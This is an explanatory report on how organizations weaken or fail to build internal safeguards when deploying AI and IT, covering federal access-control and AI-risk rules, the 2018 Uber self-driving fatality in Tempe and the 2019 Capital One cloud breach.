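# How organizations weaken internal safeguards to speed up AI and IT deployment

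## Access controls, review steps and who may waive them

Internal safeguards, which auditors call controls, are the rules, technical settings and review steps an organization uses to prevent or detect harm from its own computer systems and their users. Examples include a login prompt and a rule that a second person must approve a large payment. Access controls set who may see, change or run what in a system. A pre-deployment review is a check that a new or changed system must pass before it goes into use.

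Access controls and review steps take time and staff, so organizations that want to deploy AI or replace old computer systems quickly always have a reason to trim them. Some of that trimming is justified, because a safeguard such as a form that nobody reads offers no protection. The cases of Uber, Capital One, the US Treasury, the Social Security Administration, Meta, Amazon, the Pentagon and OpenAI raise the questions of when a push for efficiency erodes safeguards and which institutional designs prevent it.

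Even well-run safeguards sometimes fail. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, sets out the rules for US federal agencies in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book. The Green Book describes internal control as a process that gives "reasonable assurance, not absolute assurance" that an organization will meet its objectives. Human error, biased judgment and collusion between employees can all defeat a control. So can management override, in which a manager sets aside a control that binds everyone else.

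GAO also distinguishes preventive controls, which stop an unwanted event from occurring, from detective controls, which find it afterwards and help only if someone corrects the problem in time. It advises managers to consider preventive controls first because they generally use resources most efficiently. If a preventive control would work better but managers cannot put it in place, they should make detective controls stronger and faster. By that logic, an organization that removes a check before release should monitor the system more closely afterwards.

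### One request for access

An analyst at a benefits agency who wants to study late payments might ask to use the payment database, which holds names, bank details and amounts. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) describes the Treasury's rules for such requests to use its own payment systems. The report audits the access that the Treasury gave to its DOGE team, which the new administration set up in January 2025 to modernize federal technology.

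The Treasury first assigns every position a sensitivity level based on the role's risk, and the person filling it must pass a matching background check. General security and privacy training is due within five days of getting access, while people in specialized roles must take additional courses before they get access. The analyst must also sign rules of behavior before getting access. Among other things, these forbid revealing data unless the job requires it or someone has approved it in writing. GAO notes that without the signature, the organization will find it hard to hold the analyst accountable.

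Next, the people who manage the system and its security decide on the request. The governing principle is least privilege, which NIST's *least privilege* defines as restricting users, and programs acting for them, to the minimum access their tasks require. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, writes the security standards that federal agencies must follow.) Our analyst needs to read payment records but not change them, so the right grant is read-only access to the relevant tables until the study ends. An administrator then creates the account. The access granted can differ from the access approved, so GAO recommended that the Treasury's payment bureau compare the two, and the bureau agreed.

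Once the analyst has access, logs record what the account does and staff review them for signs of misuse. Software that scans outgoing messages can block an email containing payment data if someone has configured it to detect such data. When the analyst leaves, Treasury policy calls for removing access within two business days, holding an exit interview and collecting a signature on the duties that continue after departure. A change of role should also prompt an access review, since the new work may require different access.

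Each step relies on the ones before it, so a missed step can carry through to later ones. Officials at the payment bureau let one DOGE team member into payment systems without a signed copy of the rules because the person already had a bureau laptop. Employees were supposed to sign before getting a laptop, but nobody checked whether this person had. The bureau told GAO that the Treasury has since set up a process for collecting the signature, but neither the bureau nor the Treasury had yet supplied documents to show it.

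Every step in the sequence uses separation of duties, the rule that the person who requests or performs an action may not also approve it. NIST's glossary entry *SoD* gives the example of a paycheck, where whoever authorizes it should not be able to prepare it. A stricter form is the two-person rule, under which any authorized user may start an operation but a different one must complete it. The control text in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* applies the same reasoning to security staff. It bars those who administer access from also administering the audit function, since they could otherwise grant access and erase the record of it. Two people can still collude. If an office has too few people to separate duties, the Green Book requires managers to design another control against the same risk.

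### One release

The same agency might also want an AI tool that decides which benefit claims to pay at once and which to hold for checks. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), contains the main federal rules. It orders agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the tool's output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A tool that decides whether to hold back benefit payments clearly meets that definition.

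The agency must first complete an impact assessment that covers the tool's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and the costs. It must also test the tool under conditions that reflect real use. If a vendor will not share the code or the model, the agency has to test the tool by sending queries and studying the answers. A reviewer who took no part in development then looks for gaps in the assessment, and the reviewer's comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk.

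That reviewer works inside the agency. Fully independent oversight means review by people whose pay, jobs and budget do not depend on those they review, and a colleague in the same agency may fall well short of that standard.

Organizations use change management to check whether a particular version of the software works, which approval of the tool's purpose does not settle. As GAO describes it, each change goes through authorization, documentation, testing and independent review. Engineers then usually release the software in stages. They might turn the tool on for one office, compare its errors with those of the old process, and widen the release only if the results are acceptable. If they aren't, engineers can roll back to the previous version. Rollback cannot recall a letter that wrongly refused someone's claim. It also requires a working old version and someone with the authority to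 order it.

After release, agencies must monitor high-impact tools, train the people who operate them and offer affected individuals a timely human review where appropriate. If a tool does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely stop using it. The Executive Office of the President exempts pilots of limited scale and duration from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. Pilots must still apply the practices where practicable, but people can opt out only "when possible", so an agency can try a tool on real claimants before completing the full review.

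The deadline for meeting these requirements was April 3, 2026. For *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had complied. Some, including NASA and the Labor Department, had met the requirements. Others still had work to finish or had reclassified uses, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. It is hard to tell from outside whether an agency reclassified a use to correct an overly cautious label or to avoid the rules quickly.

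### Who may accept the risk

No review removes all risk, so someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision to go ahead despite a known risk instead of reducing it. A waiver is formal permission to skip a requirement that would otherwise apply. Whoever waives a test usually also accepts the risk that the test would have measured.

For federal computer systems, the decision takes the form of an authorization to operate, without which no system may run. NIST's *authorization to operate* defines it as a senior federal official's decision to authorize the system and explicitly accept the risk to the agency, individuals, other organizations and the nation. The official receives the security and privacy plans, the assessment reports, and a plan for fixing known weaknesses (NIST, 2021). The official weighs these against the needs of the mission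 and may attach conditions.

The guide's two most important rules here are that the system's owner may not be the authorizing official, because of the conflict of interest, and that the authorizing official may delegate the preparatory work but never the acceptance of risk. The owner has promised a launch date, so an owner who could also accept the risk would be judging their own work under deadline pressure. The authorizing official can still face some of that pressure. CMS, the agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid health programs, makes its chief information officer the authorizing official, and in most organizations a chief information officer is also responsible for delivering technology on time.

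Federal policy on AI use, set out in a memo from the Executive Office of the President, calls for trained and accountable officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept risk. A footnote encourages agencies to choose officials who are responsible for the mission outcome of the AI use. One argument for this is that such officials know what the tool is for and see the harm delay does, while a distant official may sign whatever arrives. But they are also the people who most want the tool. The AI process does not replace the authorization to operate, so a system that needs both must still go to a separate official for that authorization.

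Waivers of the AI safeguards are decided at a higher level, by the chief AI officer, who may not delegate the power. The officer must find in writing that meeting the requirement would either leave people's safety or rights less protected overall or be "an unacceptable impediment" to the agency's most important work. The second ground can allow waivers for the sake of speed. The same memo also makes the officer responsible for promoting AI adoption, so one person both promotes AI and decides when to waive its safeguards. Disclosure and review requirements partly offset this. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary where the law allows.

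Outside government, the power to waive safeguards can sit even lower in the organization. In EDUCAUSE Review's *Hotline* (2026), a column on security in universities, a reader complains of department heads who sign risk acceptance forms because a second login step or a scheduled software fix annoys them. The columnist, the security consultant Michael Corn, replies that acceptance works only as a "costly, visible signal", and that when it is easy and local it becomes a permission slip. He recalls an attacker working for a foreign state who used seven-year-old credentials from a business school machine to reach a campus data center, and from there a marine sciences unit. This is one practitioner's experience, not evidence of how often such cases occur, but it shows how a dean who accepts a risk for one school can also accept it for other units without their knowledge.

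### Six ways to lose a safeguard

Safeguards disappear in different ways, and the differences affect both the blame and the repair. The examples here are invented.

- Someone bypasses it. The control still stands, but a person goes around it without permission. A contractor who is waiting for an account borrows a colleague's password to finish a report.
- Someone with authority waives it. A transport agency's director signs a memo that lets a new ticketing system open before its security test, because a holiday weekend is coming.
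- Someone switches it off. An administrator at a warehouse firm disables the alarm on large data exports, which keeps interrupting a nightly job, and forgets to turn it back on.
- Nobody builds it before a migration. A hospital moves patient records to a cloud service. The old system flagged staff who opened the files of relatives; the new one has no such check, and the project plan never listed it.
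- The organization hands it to a machine. An insurer's engineers used to read every change to the pricing software. Now an AI model approves most changes and sends people only the ones it rates as risky.
- Too few reviewers remain. A bank keeps its rule that a specialist must approve each request for customer data, but cuts the specialists from twelve to two. They approve 300 requests a day, mostly unread.

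A single episode can combine several of these, and they leave different evidence. A waiver should leave a signature and a reason, and a disabled alarm often leaves a log entry. A control that nobody built leaves no record, so organizations migrating to a new system should list the old system's protections before shutting it down. Understaffing is perhaps the hardest to see, because every form still has an approval on it.

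Not every item on the list is a fault. A waiver may be lawful and wise, and replacing a person with a machine can improve a control. GAO considers automated controls generally more reliable than manual ones because they are less prone to human error. This is most true of fixed rules, such as rejecting a payment with no account number. Whether it is true of an AI model's judgment of risk depends on how often the model misses problems a person would have caught, which the organization has to measure.

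### What each kind of evidence can establish

A completed audit is the best evidence of whether a safeguard existed and worked. In the Treasury audit, GAO compared access requests with actual accounts, read logs, studied the bureau's forensic analysis of a laptop and interviewed officials, then rated 14 controls. Its professional standards required "sufficient, appropriate evidence" for the findings. However, a rating of "not implemented" meant that the bureau had supplied no evidence of carrying out a control, which doesn't prove that nobody did. GAO had completed its work on the controls but marked its account of who had access to which systems as preliminary. One employee had looked at data over the shoulders of bureau staff, and the bureau could not list the systems involved because no log tied that viewing to the employee. Audits can seldom reconstruct unrecorded activity, and they are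 better at finding a missing control than at showing that haste was the reason.

Breach and accident investigations provide stronger evidence of cause. Investigators start from a known harm and work backwards, so they can often show which missing safeguard let it happen. But because investigations follow harm, they leave out organizations that skipped the same check and were lucky. Hindsight also makes the decisive warning look more obvious than it was.

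Sworn statements and admissions come next. A witness who lies under oath risks punishment. A company that admits a failure against its own interest is usually believable about the failure, but less so about how small it was. A complaint in a lawsuit is an allegation until a court finds the facts or the other side concedes them.

Whistleblowers can reveal things that auditors didn't think to ask about, and they sometimes bring emails or system records that others can check. Without such records, a disclosure is one person's account of what they saw from their position in the organization. It may be entirely right, but it remains an allegation until someone with access to the systems confirms it.

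Press reports are often the earliest source and, for private companies, sometimes the only one. They can establish that a document exists, that an organization gave a certain answer, or that several employees gave the same account, but readers can rarely check whether the reporting is complete. A report that reproduces an internal memo deserves more weight than one that relies on unnamed people. The memo may even be better evidence of what managers ordered than an audit that did not cover the question.

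## Uber's self-driving test cars and the 2018 Tempe death

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. An employee, whom Uber called the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed.

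The fullest account is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents to find their causes but does not assign legal blame. Its investigators had the car's data, video of the operator, company records and interviews, and placed supporting reports in a public docket.

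### The last 5.6 seconds

The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the recorded data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|--|--|--|--|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
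| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
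| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognized, braking held back |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alarm sounds and a gradual slowdown is planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the alarm because it was approaching a right turn on its route, not because of Herzberg.

The software predicted an object's path by combining the object's past positions with a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle in a lane, for instance, the goal was to drive along that lane. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, part of the docket, the software discarded the past positions whenever the classification changed. It therefore treated Herzberg as a new object with no history each time it switched between "vehicle", "unknown" and "bicycle". Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Although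 Herzberg was walking steadily from left to right, the software alternately treated her as stationary and as moving parallel to the car.

The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could still have predicted from her movement that she would cross, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people crossed there and elsewhere outside crosswalks. Its training covered jaywalkers, its operators met them routinely, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

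When Uber's software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, a step Uber called action suppression. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required a very abrupt change in braking, or braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, roughly three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. During the delay, the software rechecked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator was supposed to take over, although no alarm sounded when the delay began. After that, the car would brake up to its limit only if doing so would prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even if braking harder would have softened the impact.

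Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms could trigger extreme and unnecessary maneuvers. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay could make technical sense in a system still under development, but concluded that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

### Volvo's emergency braking

The XC90 came from the factory with a system that warned of imminent collisions, including with pedestrians and cyclists, and then braked automatically. Uber had the car switch this system off whenever Uber's own software was driving. Uber and Volvo told NTSB that their radars used the same frequencies and would probably have misread each other's signals, and that the brake module could not rank competing commands from the two systems. NTSB acknowledged the technical difficulty but concluded that Uber had removed a layer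 of protection without replacing its full capabilities. Disabling the Volvo system did not violate any federal standard because none required it.

Within about nine months of the crash, Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority. This suggests that Uber could have solved the conflict before testing on public roads if it had accepted some delay.

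Volvo simulated what its system would have done in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even with no response from the driver, the simulated car avoided her in 17 variations because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

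Those results call for caution because Volvo was testing its own product, assumed ideal sensors, and had the pedestrian walk in a straight line at constant speed. The real car was also traveling slightly above 43 mph, the top speed NTSB gives for the system's pedestrian function. But tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, support the general result. It drove the same model at the same speed toward a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. NTSB wrote that the Volvo system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

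Uber's software recognized the emergency only 0.2 seconds after Volvo's system would have started braking in the simulation. If the simulation is roughly right, the one-second delay and the limits on braking may have mattered as much as the misclassifications.

### One operator, seldom checked

When the Tempe operator joined Uber in 2017, each test car carried two people. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber merged the two jobs in September and October of that year, about five months before the crash. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made logging simple enough for one person, and that the change let it add test vehicles. Other developers, including General Motors' Cruise, used two operators, according to Fortune (2019).

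The NTSB agreed that the tablet made logging easier, but found that the remaining operator had more to do than before, including looking away from the road to use the tablet. She also no longer had a colleague with her who might have spotted a hazard or reminded her to watch for one.

While the car was moving, the operator spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had placed her phone. Streaming records show that a television program played throughout the trip. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data did not show this use. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time, but the operator looked up about one second before impact.

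The NTSB described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying close attention to a machine that seldom fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. Research from aviation, shipping and industry shows that people are poor at this kind of monitoring, and worse at detecting failures when they are rare. A human backup therefore becomes less dependable as the software improves, unless someone checks that the person is still watching.

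Uber could have used the cameras pointing at its operators to monitor them. It said managers made random spot checks but could not document how often, and it acknowledged that checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, those checks still identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine, although NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes a policy of dismissing operators who handled a phone while operating a test car. Because most checks followed a report, the 18 cases cannot show how common phone use was, but Uber knew from them that some operators were breaking the policy.

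Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the Tempe operator before the crash. The NTSB concluded that Uber could monitor its operators but rarely did, and that removing the second operator made this worse. Streetsblog reported that Uber later acknowledged it had underestimated how difficult the operators' task would be.

### Who was responsible for safety

Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people. The NTSB found that it had a technical team for system safety but no operational safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. For guidance, the unit relied on general company values such as "We do the right thing. Period."

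The head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. This made one person responsible for both running the tests and judging their risk, which separation of duties is meant to prevent. Uber also failed to enforce some of its own rules. Its policy required drug tests before employment, at random and after a crash, but the operator never took one, even after Herzberg's death. Investigators ruled out impairment as a factor, so the NTSB treated the missing tests as evidence of how Uber handled its own rules. The accident report includes no explanation from Uber for the lack of a safety plan or manager.

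The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture, meaning the organization's shared attitudes and habits in managing risk. The other two contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

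### Evidence of schedule pressure

The NTSB did not mention a deadline in any of its 19 findings. The best evidence that Uber gave up a safeguard to move faster is that Uber said it used a single operator partly to put more test cars on the road. This shows that Uber wanted to expand testing, but not that managers knowingly accepted more danger to meet a deadline.

The evidence of a deadline comes from the press. Streetsblog (2018) relayed a report by Timothy Lee of Ars Technica that Uber was rushing to meet an internal goal of carrying paying passengers in self-driving cars in Arizona by the end of the year. It also cited Amir Efrati of The Information, whose two anonymous sources at Uber said the company had tuned emergency braking to be less sensitive to unidentified objects. Fewer sudden stops make a ride more comfortable, which would matter to a company preparing to carry paying passengers.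 But neither report shows that the deadline caused the tuning, and Uber's stated worry about false alarms would explain the braking delay on its own.

Good test results may also have led Uber to weaken its safeguards. In a statement attached to the NTSB's report, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg wrote that Uber dropped the second operator because testing was going so well and logging had become easier. He called this automation complacency on the company's part. On his account, managers made the same mistake as the operator, and could have made it even if they had no launch date to meet.

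### Legal responsibility and Uber's changes

Prosecutors did not charge Uber (Streetsblog, 2019). The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, so no civil trial examined the company's responsibility toward them. Federal law bars the use of NTSB accident reports in lawsuits for damages, so the agency's conclusions could not have settled such a case.

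Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state a week later, and the company closed its Tempe operation in May. After an internal audit and an outside review, it resumed public-road testing on December 20, 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

By then Uber had restored or replaced most of the missing safeguards. Two operators rode in each car, and Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. The driving software kept an object's history when its classification changed, accounted for jaywalking, and braked hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a crash. Uber also removed the one-second delay. It told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, although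 it had tested this only at low speed.

Uber created a separate safety department and made its operational safety and training teams independent of the teams developing and testing the cars. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018 and reported that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber ran this test itself on a scenario it already knew, so the result cannot show how the new software would handle unfamiliar ones.

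Uber's head of self-driving safety, Nat Beuse, said the company deeply regretted the death and remained committed to improving its program, according to *NTSB US oversight of selfdriving vehicles is lacking*. Laing (2020), in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*, reported that the company promised in August 2020 to publish more safety information. Uber had expected its full safety management system to take four or five years, but another developer acquired its self-driving unit in the meantime.

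### US oversight since the crash

At the time of the crash, Arizona required no application or safety plan from companies testing with a person in the car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. By late 2019 only 16 developers had submitted one, while California alone had issued testing permits to 62. The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019) reported that an NTSB investigator said some of the assessments read "like marketing brochures". Board member Jennifer Homendy accused NHTSA of having "put technology advancement here before saving lives".

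The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the assessments mandatory and judge whether each plan had adequate safeguards, including operator monitoring. It also urged Arizona to have experts review a company's safety plan before allowing tests. NHTSA said it would review the recommendations, according to Claims Journal's *Fatal Self-Driving Uber Crash Prompts Call for Tighter Oversight* (2019).

Pennsylvania acted sooner, issuing guidance in July 2018 that called for a second person in cars tested above 25 mph or extra training for a lone operator. State officials said the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the guidance. The permit process was voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state had obtained permits by 2019. Arizona had not changed its requirements by then, so another company could still test there as Uber had.

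In *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (NTSB, 2021), NTSB again asked NHTSA to have developers provide safety-critical information about test systems and to have someone evaluate it. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, a web page with entries as late as September 2024, lists both Tempe recommendations to NHTSA without a closing date. It also states that no federal risk-management requirements exist for testing automated vehicles on public roads. Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, but it does not require anyone to review a test program's safeguards before the cars go on the road.

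## Capital One's move to the cloud and the 2019 breach

Capital One, one of the largest US banks, set up some safeguards badly when it moved its computer systems to the cloud, whereas Uber had switched off an emergency brake that worked. In March 2019 an intruder copied the records of about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. PRMIA's *Capital One 2019 Cloud Breach* (2026), a case study from an association of risk managers, calls the theft one of the most widely cited examples of cloud security failure.

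Cloud computing means renting processing power and storage over the internet instead of running one's own data centers. Other financial firms leaned toward private clouds, which sit behind a firm's own firewalls and win regulators' approval more easily, according to CIO Dive. Capital One tried a private cloud first, but Forrester analyst Lauren Nelson said it fell short of its target. In 2015 the bank announced that it would consolidate its data centers and build on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a public cloud. It had eight data centers in 2014 and planned to have none by the end of 2020, according to *After the Capital One Breach, Should Big Business Fear the Public Cloud?* (Hackett, 2019). AWS says the bank closed the last one in 2020.

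### How two errors combined

Capital One used a web application firewall, which is meant to block hostile requests from the internet. The bank had misconfigured it, so some outside commands could reach a server in its cloud environment. ISACA's *What We Should Learn From the Capital One Data Breach* explains that those commands obtained credentials for an access role, a set of permissions that a cloud customer can give to a program. Anyone with those credentials could open the bank's stored files, because the role had permission to do so.

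A correctly configured firewall would have blocked the route to the credentials, and a role with narrower permissions would have made them nearly useless. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, quoted in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services In Capital One Breach*, AWS's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, blamed the firewall error and added that Capital One's permissions were "likely broader than intended". He also wrote that the type of attack was not the main factor. Amazon had an interest in blaming its customer. Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren later argued that Amazon shared responsibility because it had not secured its services against this type of attack, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden and Warren to FTC*.

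In *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach*, Neto, Madnick and colleagues cite an FBI figure of more than 700 storage folders that the intruder could access. They conclude that the bank managed credentials but did not apply least privilege. They worked from public records without access to the bank's systems, but the size of the theft supports their conclusion, because a firewall has no evident need to read 14 years of credit card applications.

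The intruder, Paige Thompson, had left an engineering job at AWS more than two years before she began breaking into its customers' accounts. According to the Ninth Circuit's 2025 opinion in her criminal case, *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson*, she obtained credentials from at least 200 entities and stole data from at least 30. Capital One's errors were therefore probably not unusual, and haste at one bank cannot explain all of these intrusions.

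Most of the data she took from Capital One came from card applications made between 2005 and early 2019, which included names, addresses, birth dates and incomes. Capital One (2019) said the data also included about 140,000 US Social Security numbers, 80,000 linked bank account numbers and 1 million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. In January 2021, the company found about 4,700 more people whose Social Security numbers had been exposed, according to its incident page.

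The bank had encrypted its data, but the intruder's access also allowed her to decrypt it. The bank had also replaced most Social Security numbers with substitute values, called tokens. This safeguard did not depend on the encryption because it used a different method and different keys, so more than 99 percent of the Social Security numbers stayed secure.

### What the regulator found

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, examined Capital One in 2019 and issued two orders in August 2020, one imposing a fine and the other requiring corrective action. Both orders contain the same findings, which the bank neither admitted nor denied. No court tested the findings, but the OCC had the power to inspect the bank's systems and records, and outside commentators did not have that power.

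The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) on repairs first finds that "in or around 2015" Capital One failed to establish effective risk assessment processes before moving its operations to the cloud. A proper assessment would identify what data is moving, who will be able to reach it, and which existing protections need replacing. The OCC also found that the bank had not properly designed and implemented certain network security controls, had inadequate controls against data loss, and did not deal effectively with alerts.

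Those weaknesses closely match the theft, since a firewall is a network security control and data-loss controls are meant to catch large transfers of customer records. Neto and colleagues note that the bank's logs had recorded the intruder's activity, but nobody at the bank acted on them. However, the OCC did not link its findings to particular steps in the breach.

Capital One had described its preparations very differently. In 2018 George Brady, an executive vice president, said in a statement published by AWS that the bank built a risk framework "before we moved a single workload", and that it met the same standard as the framework for the bank's own data centers. Brady and the OCC could both be right, because the OCC objected that the risk assessment was not effective, and a bank can write a thorough framework but fail to check whether each system follows it.

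### What the auditors reported and how the board responded

Large banks usually organize their oversight in three lines of defense. The teams that run the systems manage the risks, a separate risk department challenges their judgment, and internal auditors check both and report to a committee of the board. The OCC found that Capital One's internal auditors had missed numerous weaknesses and gaps in the cloud environment and had not effectively reported the ones they did find to the board's audit committee.

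The OCC found that internal audit did raise "certain concerns" but that the board failed to take effective action to hold management accountable for them, particularly those about gaps in internal controls. The OCC did not publish the concerns or the dates when auditors raised them. They may not have involved the firewall or the access role, so it is uncertain whether a firmer board would have prevented the theft.

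Unlike Uber's self-driving unit, which had no dedicated safety manager, Capital One had auditors, an audit committee and a board with the authority to demand repairs, but their presence did not ensure that anyone fixed the problems.

Employees described similar frustrations to the Wall Street Journal. According to Computing's *Capital One management was alerted by staff of multiple security issues*, the Journal's sources said that about a third of the cybersecurity unit left in 2018, that some staff worried about slow repairs to firewall flaws, and that security software bought in 2017 was still not installed more than a year later. American Banker's *Daley reunites with Scharf at Wells; Capital One demotes cybersecurity chief* summarizes another Journal report, in which departing employees complained that executives had not fully addressed the lapses they flagged.

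These are allegations, some from people who disliked the security chief's management. They are consistent with the OCC's findings about follow-up, but the OCC did not confirm any of the details. A bank spokeswoman told the Journal that Capital One was "constantly developing and adapting" to changing threats and would learn from the incident.

### Removed, never built, or built badly

The OCC describes protections that Capital One failed to establish in its new cloud environment. This resembles an organization moving its records without rebuilding the checks that protected them. The OCC's findings don't indicate that the bank dismantled or formally waived a working safeguard.

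"Never rebuilt" still overstates the evidence, because it implies that the old data centers had sound versions of the same controls. The OCC did not say whether they did, and it ordered better risk assessment for the older systems as well as the cloud. Some controls also existed in the cloud but worked poorly. Capital One had a firewall, access roles and logs, so a reviewer who checked only that these existed could have approved the system.

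Disabled, missing and badly built safeguards need different remedies. A second approval or an alert can catch someone switching off a safeguard, but neither would have helped at Capital One if nobody switched anything off. To find a missing control, the bank would have needed a list of the protections each system should have. It would have had to test its controls to find a badly built one, for instance by checking whether the firewall's role could open customer files.

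The OCC required Capital One to compile an inventory of its cloud controls and base its testing on that inventory. The bank then had to track and fix each gap, or record a decision by the appropriate people to accept the risk.

The evidence that speed caused these failures is weaker. The OCC did not mention a deadline or find that managers skipped the risk assessment to save time. Soon after the breach, an unnamed security executive at a competitor told CyberScoop that it "could be the result of trying too many new things", but this was speculation. A rushed start may explain why gaps appeared, but it does not explain why they lasted, since the bank had about four years between the start of the migration and the theft to correct them. When it announced the fine, the OCC (2020) criticized the bank for failing to correct the deficiencies in a timely manner.

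### The bank's defense of the cloud

Capital One said this type of vulnerability was not specific to the cloud, because the same elements of infrastructure are found in ordinary data centers. It also said its cloud operating model let it quickly diagnose and fix the problem and determine its impact.

The dates support the claim about quick diagnosis. An outsider alerted the bank on July 17, 2019, and the bank confirmed the theft two days later. The bank said it fixed the configuration immediately, checked that the same error existed nowhere else in its systems, and extended its automated scanning to look for the error continuously. Central logs and settings that engineers can change through software plausibly make such work faster, but Capital One offered no comparison with a similar breach in its own data centers.

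Detection was much slower. The bank dated the theft to March 22 and 23, nearly four months before the tip. According to the Ninth Circuit, Thompson had sent messages about the stolen data to Kat Valentine, a cybersecurity professional, who reported it to the bank. Capital One deserves some credit for having a program for outside researchers to report problems. But its own monitoring had missed the theft, and it learned of the theft through the program only because Thompson had told people about it.

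The bank's point about ordinary data centers is fair when applied to the firewall. The cloud may still have increased the potential harm, because one role gave access to a very large store of records and a shared platform let Thompson search many companies for similar mistakes. Capital One continued its migration after the breach, according to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*.

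### Penalties and repairs

In its second *Consent Order* (2020), the OCC fined the bank $80 million for unsafe or unsound practices that were "part of a pattern of misconduct". A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach*, called the case "a landmark enforcement action", but the fine equaled only about 0.3 percent of Capital One's 2018 revenue of $28 billion. The bank also settled customers' lawsuits for $190 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*. A federal court gave the settlement preliminary approval in February 2022.

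The OCC's required repairs covered every level of oversight:

- The board had to appoint a compliance committee with a majority of outside directors and send the OCC quarterly progress reports.
- Management had to explain to the board why it had not dealt with important cloud risks in time.
- The risk department had to challenge the technology teams' own estimates of cyber risk.
- Internal audit had to look for gaps in its coverage, reassess its staff's expertise and give the audit committee more detail about late or ineffective repairs.

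The OCC also barred the bank from making any material technology change until it had submitted a comprehensive risk assessment to the OCC's examiner. This restriction took effect once the bank submitted its plan for improving risk assessment. The examiner did not have to approve the assessment, so the OCC could see what the bank was about to do while leaving the decision to the bank.

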